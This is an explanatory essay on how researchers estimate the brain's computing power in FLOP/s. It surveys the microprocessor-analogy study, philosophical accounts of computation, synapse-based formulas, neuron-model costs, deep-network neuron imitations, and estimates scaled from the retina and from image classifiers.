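Neuroscientists do much more than count parts, and *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether their methods can reveal which operations a system performs. Jonas and Kording applied these methods to the 6502 microprocessor, where they could check the answers. They used a simulation based on the work of another team, which had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between all 3,510 of its transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours, though they ran only the start of each.

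Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but they belong to circuits for simple jobs like adding binary digits and have no special connection with any game. A similar result in an animal could lead researchers to think that certain cells were specialized for one behavior.

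Other methods gave equally plausible and misleading results. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as a neuron's firing rate might, but they weren't directly involved in producing that brightness. Whole regions of the chip showed rhythms similar to those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were only by-products of its computation. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

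Some of the findings were correct. One method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Two matched the chip's clock signals, and one matched the signal for reading or writing memory. Another method, designed to trace influence between regions, found that the registers (small stores for the numbers in use) affect the accumulator, where results collect. But when the chip ran Pitfall, this method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

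None of this showed that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two numbers, for example) and then fetches the next, as computer science students learn. Without that knowledge, nobody can count the chip's operations. At a million ticks a second, the 6502's transistors have 3.5 × 10^9 chances to switch each second, but the chip completes at most 500,000 instructions, because each takes at least two ticks. Its literal rating is zero FLOP/s because it has no circuit for floating point arithmetic, although a programmer can build a floating point addition out of many simpler instructions.

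Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too readily from processors to brains. They also thought they would have learned more from some of their experiments if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a game. But the chip should have been easier to study than a brain, because it had only one kind of transistor and no randomness, and the experimenters had unlimited access to it. If these methods don't reveal the operations of a 6502, it is hard to have much confidence in a list of the brain's operations.

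### When does a physical system compute?

Even if we fully understood the brain's mechanisms, we might not be able to settle how many operations it performs, because philosophers disagree about what makes a physical process a computation. On the simplest view, called the mapping account, a system performs a computation if someone can match its physical states to the states of the computation so that both go through the same sequence. In a chip, for instance, we can match a low voltage to 0 and a high voltage to 1.

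Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this view makes almost everything a computer. Suppose a simple machine without inputs goes through the states ABABABA. A rock's atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so the rock is in a different state in each of seven minutes, and we can call these states *s*1 to *s*7. If we define A as "*s*1 or *s*3 or *s*5 or *s*7" and B as "*s*2 or *s*4 or *s*6", the rock also goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any sequence, so on this view the rock performs every computation of this kind.

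John Searle similarly argued in 1990 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He thought that computation is something observers assign to a system. If he is right, we can describe a brain or a wall as performing 10^15 FLOP/s or 10^30, as we please.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do. A real computation also determines what would have happened if, for example, the machine had started in state B. Chalmers found that this condition isn't strict enough by itself, because a rock with a clock and a dial inside could meet it for any machine without inputs. He therefore required the system's causal structure to match as well. If a computation handles a hundred separate digits, the system must have a hundred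 separate physical parts that affect one another as the program's rules specify. A chip meets this condition, while a wall is extremely unlikely to meet it for a program like WordStar.

This answers Searle's example but doesn't give a unique count, because Chalmers accepted that one system can perform many computations at once. A V100's tensor cores have the right causal structure for 81,920 multiplications and additions per tick, but the chip also has the right structure for the much larger number of switching events that make up those operations.

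On Gualtiero Piccinini's account, a system computes if its function is to manipulate states according to a rule that depends only on the differences between those states, not on what they are made of. Machines can do the same sum using voltages, gear positions or holes in paper. A stomach doesn't compute, because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food, and a rock doesn't because it has no function.

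For a chip, this gives us a reason to prefer one count. The V100's designers built the tensor cores to multiply and add numbers, so it makes sense to count FLOP and ignore the switching underneath. For a brain, biologists would have to find out what each part is for, and they mostly don't know. Even if they knew, there could be several levels to choose from, since an adder is a computing mechanism made of logic gates, which are computing mechanisms too. Piccinini and the neuroscientist Sonya Bahar have also argued that the brain's computation is neither digital nor analog but a kind of its own. If so, we shouldn't expect to find floating point operations in it at any level.

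Estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks doesn't require settling any of this. A computer can forecast a storm's path even though air does no arithmetic, and we can ask how many FLOP/s the forecast takes. Carlsmith likewise assumes that a computer with enough FLOP/s can do what the brain does, without assuming that the brain performs anything like a FLOP. The fact that brains are analog, noisy or have no clock is therefore no objection to his method. Such facts could still change the number, because some processes that are easy for a brain may take a lot of digital arithmetic to reproduce.

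### What is left of the chip analogy

Carlsmith would ask anyone who still wants to know how many operations per second the brain performs to choose an operation. To make the answer relevant to AI, they must also work out how many FLOP it takes to reproduce that operation, and give a reason to think that a system made of such reproductions could do the brain's tasks. They are then estimating what it takes to simulate a brain, and have to decide how closely the simulation should resemble one. The same is true of anyone who asks how many FLOP/s the brain performs, if they include processes that aren't basic arithmetic.

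Carlsmith found one version of the analogy more promising. Imagine an unfamiliar computer whose operations are nothing like FLOP, programmed by someone who may or may not be any good. Its present tasks are a poor guide to its power, so we ask what a perfect programmer could do with it. For each useful task *T* that this programmer could make the machine perform, let *m*(*T*) be the fewest FLOP/s that would do the same task on an ordinary computer. The machine's capacity *C* is the largest of these:

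*C* = max *m*(*T*)

This definition probably makes the best case for rating a brain like a chip. It passes Christiano's test: a V100 would presumably be rated at 10^14 FLOP/s, because even a perfect programmer can't get more out of it than its circuits allow. A buyer could use the rating to judge whether a machine could handle a job that needs, say, 10^17 FLOP/s, which is what a rating should be for. The rating also doesn't depend on how efficiently the brain uses its hardware at present. The person with pen and paper would show only that a brain's capacity is at least 0.002 FLOP/s.

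But it is hard to say what counts as programming a brain. If only teaching and practice count, a brain can be programmed to do whatever a person could learn with perfect teachers and unlimited time, within the limits of how brains learn. If the programmer may also adjust synapses directly, many more tasks become possible, and we need a rule against rebuilding the brain as a different device. Carlsmith thought a reasonably precise rule might be possible but didn't try to write one.

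He also considered the objection that these tasks would be much harder than anything people have in mind when they talk about human-level performance. He thought this was very likely true but not a problem, because a rating is meant to show the limits of the hardware. The objection matters more for forecasting, because the brain's capacity in this sense could be far above the FLOP/s needed to match what people actually do. Forecasters who used it as an estimate would then overstate the computing power that human-level AI needs.

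Measuring *C* would also be difficult. It requires a task for which we know the least computation any method could use, and mathematicians can rarely prove such a minimum. The standard method for multiplying large matrices, the V100's speciality, doesn't use the minimum, because Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes fewer operations.

Another, simpler defence of rating brains is that chip ratings don't account for waste. A V100 keeps the same rating even if a bad program spends most of the chip's time multiplying by zero. So perhaps we can rate a brain without knowing how well it uses its synapses, by counting spikes through synapses per second and treating the rest as software.

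A spike count seems reasonable as a measure of its own. It would let us compare a human brain with a mouse's, or with a chip whose circuits imitate neurons. But assigning one FLOP to each spike doesn't make the count equivalent to a chip's FLOP/s rating. A V100 can multiply any numbers its programmer chooses, while a synapse can only pass on a signal from one particular neuron to another. If one FLOP is enough to reproduce the effect of that signal, then a simulation of the synapse would need one FLOP per spike.

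## What does a count of neurons and synapses measure?

The usual formula for turning a count of spikes at synapses into FLOP/s is

FLOP/s = synapses × average spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike.

Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10^17.

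The first two inputs are properties of the brain that neuroscientists can measure, though so far only roughly. The third depends on the model used to represent the brain, because a synapse has no number of FLOP until someone chooses equations to describe it. Poor measurements account for a factor of 100 between the low and high results, and the choice of model accounts for another factor of 100.

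The product is therefore the computing power needed to run a particular kind of model. It is enough for the brain's tasks only if that model could do them.

### Where the inputs come from

The firing rate is hard to measure because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. On one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. In 2003 Peter Lennie avoided this problem by estimating the rate from energy use. Every spike uses energy, and the cortex has a limited supply, which Lennie calculated would support an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When he chose all his parameters to make the energy per spike low, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith gave these calculations the most weight. Some of the experts he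 consulted used rates as high as 10 spikes per second, which would raise the top of his range to 10^18 FLOP/s.

The case for one FLOP per spike is that a spike requires only the single addition described earlier, of a synaptic weight to a neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks also multiply each weight by the sending unit's output. But a spike either happens or doesn't, so the program would only be multiplying by 1 or 0 and can skip that step. If a unit's output represents a firing rate instead, the multiplication is needed, which brings the total to two FLOP. But one rate summarises several spikes, so this is still less than two FLOP per spike.

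One reason to allow more FLOP is that a spike's effect takes time. The spike opens channels that let current in for some milliseconds and then close, so the voltage rises and fades, and two inputs reinforce each other only if their effects overlap. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to reproduce a response lasting 20 milliseconds. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could summarise this response with little computation or omit it. Synapses are also unreliable, and often release no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. Paul Christiano thought imitating that with random numbers would take little computation, while the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways. Carlsmith had no measurement showing that a synapse needs 100 FLOP, but set his upper value there to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and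 leave a margin for anything he had missed.

The formula covers only what happens at synapses. A complete estimate would also include the FLOP/s for computing when each neuron fires, for learning, and for the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells. Carlsmith found it plausible, but not at all clear, that firing and learning would fit within the same range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s and that the other signals would add little.

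### Operations, bits and calculations

Earlier writers used the same formula but counted in different units. The table shows how five of them reached their results: Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who both worked on nanotechnology, and Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and Sarpeshkar.

| Author | Multiplication | Result per second |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | 10^15 synapses × 10 impulses | 10^16 synapse operations |
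| Freitas (1996) | 10^10 neurons × 10^3 synapses × 10 firings | 10^14 bits |
| Bostrom (1998) | 10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals × 5 bits | 10^17 "ops" |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10^14 connections × 200 calculations | 2 × 10^16 calculations |
| Sarpeshkar (2010) | 2.4 × 10^14 synapses × 5 spikes | 10^15 synaptic operations |

Merkle counts each arrival of an impulse at a synapse as one operation. Counting that operation as a FLOP also assumes that one FLOP can reproduce it. Kurzweil assumed that each connection can make 200 calculations a second, which is the rate at which events could occur and is far above any plausible average rate of actual spikes.

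Freitas and Bostrom both converted bits to operations, but at different rates. Freitas counted one bit for each spike and divided by 64, because large supercomputers handled 64-bit numbers. This gave about 1.6 × 10^12 operations per second, or "about one teraflop". Bostrom counted five bits for each signal and treated each bit as an operation. A spike at one synapse therefore counts as 1/64 of an operation in Freitas's estimate and 5 operations in Bostrom's, 320 times as many. Neither conversion is based on what a computer would have to do to reproduce the spike's effect. The number of bits in a message doesn't determine how much arithmetic its receiver performs on it.

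Sarpeshkar converted synaptic operations to FLOP by listing what each operation would take: at least one FLOP for the multiplication, 40 for the response over time, and more for learning and for determining when the neuron fires. He offered his total of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 50 FLOP for each arriving spike, as a lower bound. Readers can dispute any item on his list, which they can't do with a bare count of "ops".

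Later summaries dropped the differences between units. AI Impacts gives its whole range of published estimates in FLOP/s, and reproduces a table by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom whose sources include one figure in terabytes per second. Carlsmith noted that the estimates he reviewed used different units and that he hadn't investigated how they compare with FLOP/s. He also pointed out that their agreement is weak evidence, because they share one method and would all be wrong if it were wrong.

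### How the level of detail sets the result

Working out when each neuron fires can add significantly to the total computation, even though there are 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons. A synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second or less, while many programs update every neuron a thousand times a second or more. The more frequent updates can offset the smaller number of neurons, and the computation for the neurons then depends on how detailed a model the programmer chooses. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought the neurons would add almost nothing because synapses so outnumber them.

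The simplest common choice is the integrate-and-fire model. At each step, the program lets the neuron's voltage decay a little towards its resting value and adds the inputs that have arrived. If the voltage has passed the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich calculated in 2004 that models of this type take 5 to 13 FLOP for each one-millisecond step. The figure of 13 is for his own model, which adds a second variable for the cell's slower recovery and can therefore reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons. These figures give 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 5 × 10^14 to 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

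The 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley model describes how channels for different ions open and close as the voltage changes. It needs shorter time steps because the channels react quickly, and Izhikevich estimated that it takes 120 FLOP to simulate each tenth of a millisecond. That comes to 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron and 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, about a hundred times as much as Izhikevich's own model requires, although both figures use the same facts about the brain.

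All of these models treat the neuron as a single point with one voltage. Real dendrites are long enough for the voltage to differ from branch to branch, so more detailed models divide the cell into compartments and calculate the voltage in each. If a neuron had 1,000 compartments and each took as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, simulating the brain would take about 10^20 FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report extends this series down to molecules. At each level, they multiplied the number of things to simulate by the FLOP each one needs per step and by the number of steps per second. AI Impacts and Carlsmith list these results:

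| What the simulation follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in cells | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

These estimates are very rough. Carlsmith noticed that the inputs for spiking neurons (10^15 entities, 10 FLOP each and 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10^19, not the 10^18 listed. But an error of a factor of ten hardly matters in a list that spans a factor of 10^28. Each row gives the computing power needed to meet a different standard of similarity to the brain, but the list contains no evidence about which standard a system must meet to do what a brain does.

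### Adequate for what?

How much detail a brain model needs depends on its purpose. Someone studying epilepsy drugs may need a model that includes the ion channels those drugs block. A forecaster needs only a model detailed enough to do the brain's tasks.

Carlsmith used a test that Dario Amodei had suggested to him. Processes inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that sends the right signals in response to those it receives will therefore contribute as much to the brain's performance as the cell does, however much of the cell's interior it leaves out. The test allows a great deal of simplification, because a neuron contains billions of interacting molecules and its main output is a series of spikes. It doesn't establish how closely the model's spikes must match the neuron's.

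Some neuroscientists think that a neuron's firing rate matters most, and others think that the timing of single spikes matters. Barn owls locate sounds with spikes timed to a millisecond or better, so timing matters in at least that case. But a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, which suggests that the brain doesn't rely on exact times. Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman found that one added spike, among millions, completely reorganised the firing in their simulated network within half a second. Real brains keep working despite constant noise of this kind. Carlsmith guessed that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

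Simple models predict a neuron's spikes fairly well under easy conditions. In one set of experiments that Carlsmith reviewed, researchers injected a fluctuating current into the cell body and compared the neuron's spikes with a model's. The best simple models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex, and 60% to 100% in a fast-firing type of neuron. But injecting current into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, where most of a neuron's inputs arrive and where any complicated processing would take place.

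A model can also score high while missing what matters. Carlsmith compared this to predicting the volume, common sounds and turn-taking in a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, noted that a standard score doesn't show whether the part of a visual signal that a model misses is something important, such as a tiger in the bushes. Researchers can't tell which errors matter without knowing what a circuit is for, and they don't know that for most of the brain.

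Experts fill this gap with different starting assumptions. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want evidence before adding detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before removing any. Stephen Larson, who works on the simulated worm, argued for starting from the most demanding estimate while the question is open. That is sensible when planning a simulation that must not fail, but a best guess should also give weight to the possibility that most of the detail is unnecessary.

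### A deep network for one neuron

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested how complicated a single neuron's behaviour is by training an artificial neural network to imitate it. They published the result in 2021, and Beniaguev's 2023 thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, reprints it.

Researchers used a detailed computer model of one pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. They sent random spikes to synapses all over its dendrites and recorded the voltage in the cell body and the times at which the cell fired. Then they trained neural networks to predict both from the same incoming spikes, one millisecond at a time. Matching the cell model well took five to eight layers. The best-known version has seven layers with 128 units in each.

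According to Carlsmith, the network's predictions accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. For spikes, its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.9911. This means that, given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, the network had a 99.11% chance of rating the first as more likely to contain a spike. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

Most of the depth comes from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, combined with the branching shape of the dendrites. NMDA receptors pass more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so several inputs close together on a branch can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Adding up weights seems to fail mainly because nearby inputs interact in this way.

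Carlsmith estimates that deep-network models of single neurons take 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell, with this network at the top of the range. Running it for each of 10^11 neurons would take about 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times the usual estimate for the brain. But most neurons are much simpler than the cell it models. The 2009 count of 86 billion neurons found about 69 billion in the cerebellum, most of them tiny cells with a few short dendrites. Using the network only for the 16 billion or so neurons in the cortex would cut the total to about a sixth.

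The figure of 10^21 is the computing power needed to match neurons' output to the millisecond for random inputs. Reproducing only what a neuron contributes to a task may take much less. Suppose the cells that receive its spikes respond only to whether it fires more than five times in a tenth of a second. A crude model that gets the number of spikes right but the timing of every spike wrong would then work just as well, although it would score badly against the recording. The random inputs also include many combinations that a living brain may never produce, and a network has to use some of its capacity to handle them.

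The network also imitated a detailed model of a neuron rather than a living cell. Experimenters can't yet record the inputs at all of a neuron's synapses at once, so nobody can run the same test on a living neuron. If the detailed model leaves out something important, even a network that matches it perfectly will leave that out too.

Some evidence suggests that the complexity is useful. A study whose abstract is quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026) used a training method called TwinProp on a detailed model of the same type of rat neuron. After training adjusted its inputs, this one cell classified images and sounds far better than an integrate-and-fire neuron could. It also solved 10-bit parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s among ten binary digits is odd. The cell did markedly worse without the NMDA effects or with simplified dendrites. So a model made of point neurons could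 lose abilities that real neurons have.

Replacing the lost abilities may not take 10^10 FLOP/s, since an ordinary computer solves 10-bit parity with nine elementary operations. The study also shows what a neuron can do after a researcher trains it for a task, but nobody knows which of these functions neurons perform in a living brain.

### Are human neurons harder to imitate?

Beniaguev's cell came from a rat, but the same group has since applied the method to human neurons. Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026) announced the results in July, when they appeared in *PNAS*. The university suggested that the work might inspire AI built from more powerful individual units, but the study didn't measure how much computation a human neuron needs.

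In the preprint, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, describe models of 24 pyramidal cells, 12 human and 12 rat. They adjusted the random inputs so that every cell fired about once a second, and ran 12,000 simulations of ten seconds for each. Then they trained the same network, with three layers of 128 units, to imitate each cell in turn. The worse the network did, the more complex they judged the cell to be. Their functional complexity index is

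FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2,

which is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9.

The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22, and every human cell scored higher than every rat cell. The difference also shows up in how many mistakes the network made. A cell that fires once a second is silent for the other 999 milliseconds, so 1000 × (1 − AUC) is roughly the number of silent milliseconds in each second that the network rates as more likely to contain a spike than the one that does. The network made about 5.8 such mistakes for a typical human cell and 2.8 for a typical rat cell.

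The total surface area of the dendrites explained 74% of the variation in the index. Synapses also affected the index. When the researchers gave all 24 cells rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher on average, but by less. Human NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage, and this had its full effect only when combined with the stronger currents of human synapses.

Multiplying a brain estimate by 0.38/0.22, or by 5.8/2.8, would be a mistake because the network was the same size for all the cells. Imitating a human neuron therefore took the same number of FLOP/s as imitating a rat neuron, and only the accuracy differed. Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the index depends on the network they chose, although the ranking of the cells they retested stayed the same with two or seven layers. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal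 neurons*, a review by the same group, compares one human and one rat cell and finds that the human cell was harder to match at every network depth tried. For a FLOP/s estimate, it would be useful to know how much larger a network must be to match a human cell as closely as a rat cell, but the index doesn't measure this.

*FCI neuron TCNs*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists each network the researchers released at 59 megabytes, with 32 bits (4 bytes) per weight, so each has about 15 million weights. One multiplication and one addition per weight, a thousand times a second, come to 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per network. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, close to the figure for Beniaguev's deeper network.

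The best of these smaller networks reached an AUC of 0.9928 or more for every human cell, above the 0.9911 of the seven-layer network. But the dendrites in the newer models lack the voltage-controlled channels that Beniaguev's rat cell had, so these scores don't show that human neurons are easy to imitate. Aizenbud and colleagues explain that few models of such channels have been checked against experiments, and leave them for future work. The channels may make human neurons harder to imitate than any of these numbers suggest.

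### Costs that come from the computer

Two programs that simulate the same model can need very different numbers of FLOP/s, because the number depends partly on how each program and its hardware do the arithmetic.

A program can update a synapse every time a spike arrives or at every tick of a clock. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and a tick every millisecond, the clock method makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second. Carlsmith estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses a second, so the clock method makes 1,000 to 10,000 times as many updates, most of them when no spike has arrived. Henry Markram and some other experts nevertheless use it by default in their estimates. In 2009, a team at IBM mixed the two methods by updating neurons at every step and synapses only when a spike arrived.

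In some models of learning, a synapse's weight keeps changing between spikes, so the program may have to do arithmetic for that synapse even when no spike arrives.

Zeros raise a similar problem in artificial neural networks. Most AI chips use dense arithmetic, which multiplies every weight by its input even if the input is 0. Some newer chips have circuits for sparse arithmetic, which skips the zeros. Skipping them can make a large difference in the networks that imitate neurons, because their inputs are spikes and nearly all of them are 0 in any millisecond. Judging by the file names of the released networks, all but about 400,000 of the 15 million weights are in the first layer, which receives those inputs.

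In that layer, each spike affects 128 units at 54 successive milliseconds, which takes 128 × 54 = 6,912 additions. At Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second, that comes to at most 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The two later layers still need about 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron, or 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Skipping the zeros would reduce the total from 3 × 10^21 to somewhat under 10^20 FLOP/s without changing any predictions.

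Using integers instead of floating point numbers can reduce the count of floating point operations to zero. A program could store the weights from the earlier example (0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 millivolts) in tenths of a millivolt, as 5, 3 and −2, and add them to get 6, the same answer without any floating point operations. The integers would need only a few bits, since one study that Carlsmith cites found evidence of at least 4.7 bits of information in a synapse's strength, and another source suggests 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's voltage. In estimates of the brain's FLOP/s, a "FLOP" means one simple arithmetic step, whatever the format of the numbers.

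A shortage of memory can also add arithmetic to a simulation. Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain. Storing its synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had, so his program recomputed the network's wiring at every step. An estimate of the brain's computing power based on the operations his machine performed would include this work, although brains don't have to do it.

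### A neuromorphic estimate from 2025

An estimate of the brain's computing power can depend heavily on the definition of an operation. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) propose that the brain stores and processes information in groups of neurons that they call neural spheres. They calculate the computing power of such a brain in two ways. The first gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the second gives 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

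The first method counts additions. A neuron with *s* synapses has *s* inputs to combine, which takes *s* − 1 additions, so Ma and Guo credit each spike it sends with *s* − 1 FLOP, or about 1,000 to 10,000. They multiply this by 86 billion neurons and by a firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second:

86 × 10^9 × 10^3 × 1,000 = 8.6 × 10^16

86 × 10^9 × 10^4 × 2,000 = 1.72 × 10^18

This is the usual synapse formula with one FLOP per spike and a very high firing rate, which assumes that each neuron fires again as soon as it can, half a millisecond to one millisecond after its last spike. That rate is a theoretical peak, like a chip's rating. By Lennie's calculation, a brain whose neurons fired even a fiftieth as fast would use more energy than the whole body does. With Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same method gives 8.6 × 10^12 to 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, almost exactly his own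 range for one FLOP per spike. Ma and Guo conclude that the brain is tens of millions of times as efficient as a chip, but their calculation is invalid because it divides the peak by the 20 watts that the brain uses at its ordinary firing rate.

Ma and Guo also use an unusual number format, giving each addition a precision of 34 to 138 bits, depending on how finely a neuron can distinguish the arrival times of its inputs. For the upper value, they assume that it can distinguish times down to the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, which physicists regard as the shortest meaningful interval. Their simulations used much coarser time steps of a hundredth of a millisecond.

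The second method doesn't count arithmetic at all. It starts from an estimate of the brain's memory, 7.5 × 10^18 bytes or 6 × 10^19 bits, and assumes that the brain goes through all of it every 50 milliseconds. A floating point operation has two inputs and one output, each of 64 bits, so Ma and Guo count one operation for every 3 × 64 = 192 bits:

6 × 10^19 / (192 × 0.05) ≈ 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s

By this definition, any device that reads through its memory performs floating point operations, so a hard disk would get a FLOP/s rating even though it only stores data. The definition also makes the answer proportional to the memory estimate, which again assumes that neurons can distinguish moments a Planck time apart. The memory estimate extrapolates from groups of five neurons to a whole brain by assuming that the groups combine into larger ones in a repeating, fractal pattern.

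Ma and Guo concede that their proposed architecture isn't well suited to floating point operations, and that brains need their own measure instead of FLOP/s. The highest results of their two methods differ by less than a factor of four, but the methods agree much less when the second uses their conservative estimate of the brain's memory. That estimate, 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, assumes that the groups of neurons are only loosely connected. It leads to a result of about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the first method's lowest result.

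## What do comparisons with software, energy use and communication measure?

Estimating the brain's FLOP/s by counting synapses requires deciding how much arithmetic reproduces what a synapse does. Other methods avoid that decision but require different ones. One method takes a program that already does part of the brain's work and scales up the FLOP/s it uses, which requires deciding what counts as the same work. Others start from the brain's energy supply or the rate at which its cells exchange signals, and require deciding how to convert watts or signals into FLOP/s.

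### A robot's eye and a human retina

Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs did similar work. About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Moravec took each fibre to report an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect either, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. A program that did the same job would therefore need

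10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which makes 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. But volume is only one way to compare the two. Carlsmith tried several others:

| Basis of comparison | Brain relative to retina | Whole brain, calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
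| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Volume or mass | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

In the 1998 exchange of comments between Moravec, Robin Hanson and others, Anders Sandberg argued for comparing the brain with the retina by number of neurons, because tissues with different structures can't be compared by volume. He concluded that Moravec's figure was ten to a hundred times too small. This seems to be a slip, because if the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, Moravec's figure is too large.

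Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume. He accepted that the retina is not typical of the brain. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, evolution may have packed more computation into it than into other tissue, which would make the 10^14 estimate too high. But the estimate could also be too low, because the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent and may have evolved better designs.

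Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in brightness and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Carlsmith therefore made a second estimate from two neural networks that researchers had trained to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells.

The first network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of one cell's output. Most of this is image processing that the cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP, or about 10^7 per cell. The second network takes about 10^8 FLOP per cell if the cells share no processing. For a million cells, the two networks need 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure for the same retina. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

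Predicting when each cell fires is harder than finding edges, and nobody knows how much of that difficulty matters for seeing. Carlsmith suspected that the networks use more computation than the retina's job requires. EfficientNet-B2, the image classifier from the earlier example of recognising faces, takes in 60 times as many values per image as the first network but uses half as many FLOP/s at ten images a second. It also names what is in the picture, which the retina can't do.

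### An image classifier and the visual cortex

Carlsmith also used EfficientNet-B2 for an estimate based on the visual cortex. On a standard test, the correct label is among the program's top five guesses for about 95% of pictures, which is roughly human accuracy. To get from the program's 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second to a whole brain, Carlsmith needed two more numbers:

brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × *h* / *s*

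*h* is how many times more FLOP/s the program would need to recognise images as well as people do, and *s* is the share of the brain's capacity that people use to recognise images. The table gives his three sets of guesses. V1 is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes.

| Estimate | *h* | Capacity used to recognise images | *s* | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10^13 to 10^14 |
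| Middle | 100 | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1,000 | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The value of *h* depends on what counts as the same function. EfficientNet-B2 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, while people recognise about 5,000 faces and can pick out a particular mug or chair. People also notice when a child is in danger, though it is hard to say whether that counts as recognition. Image classifiers lost about 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on one collection of photographs of everyday objects that were unlike the photographs they had trained on. Carlsmith's factor of 100 is roughly the increase in computation needed to run a larger network that copes better with such photographs. He said that the further factor of ten, which makes 1,000, was arbitrary.

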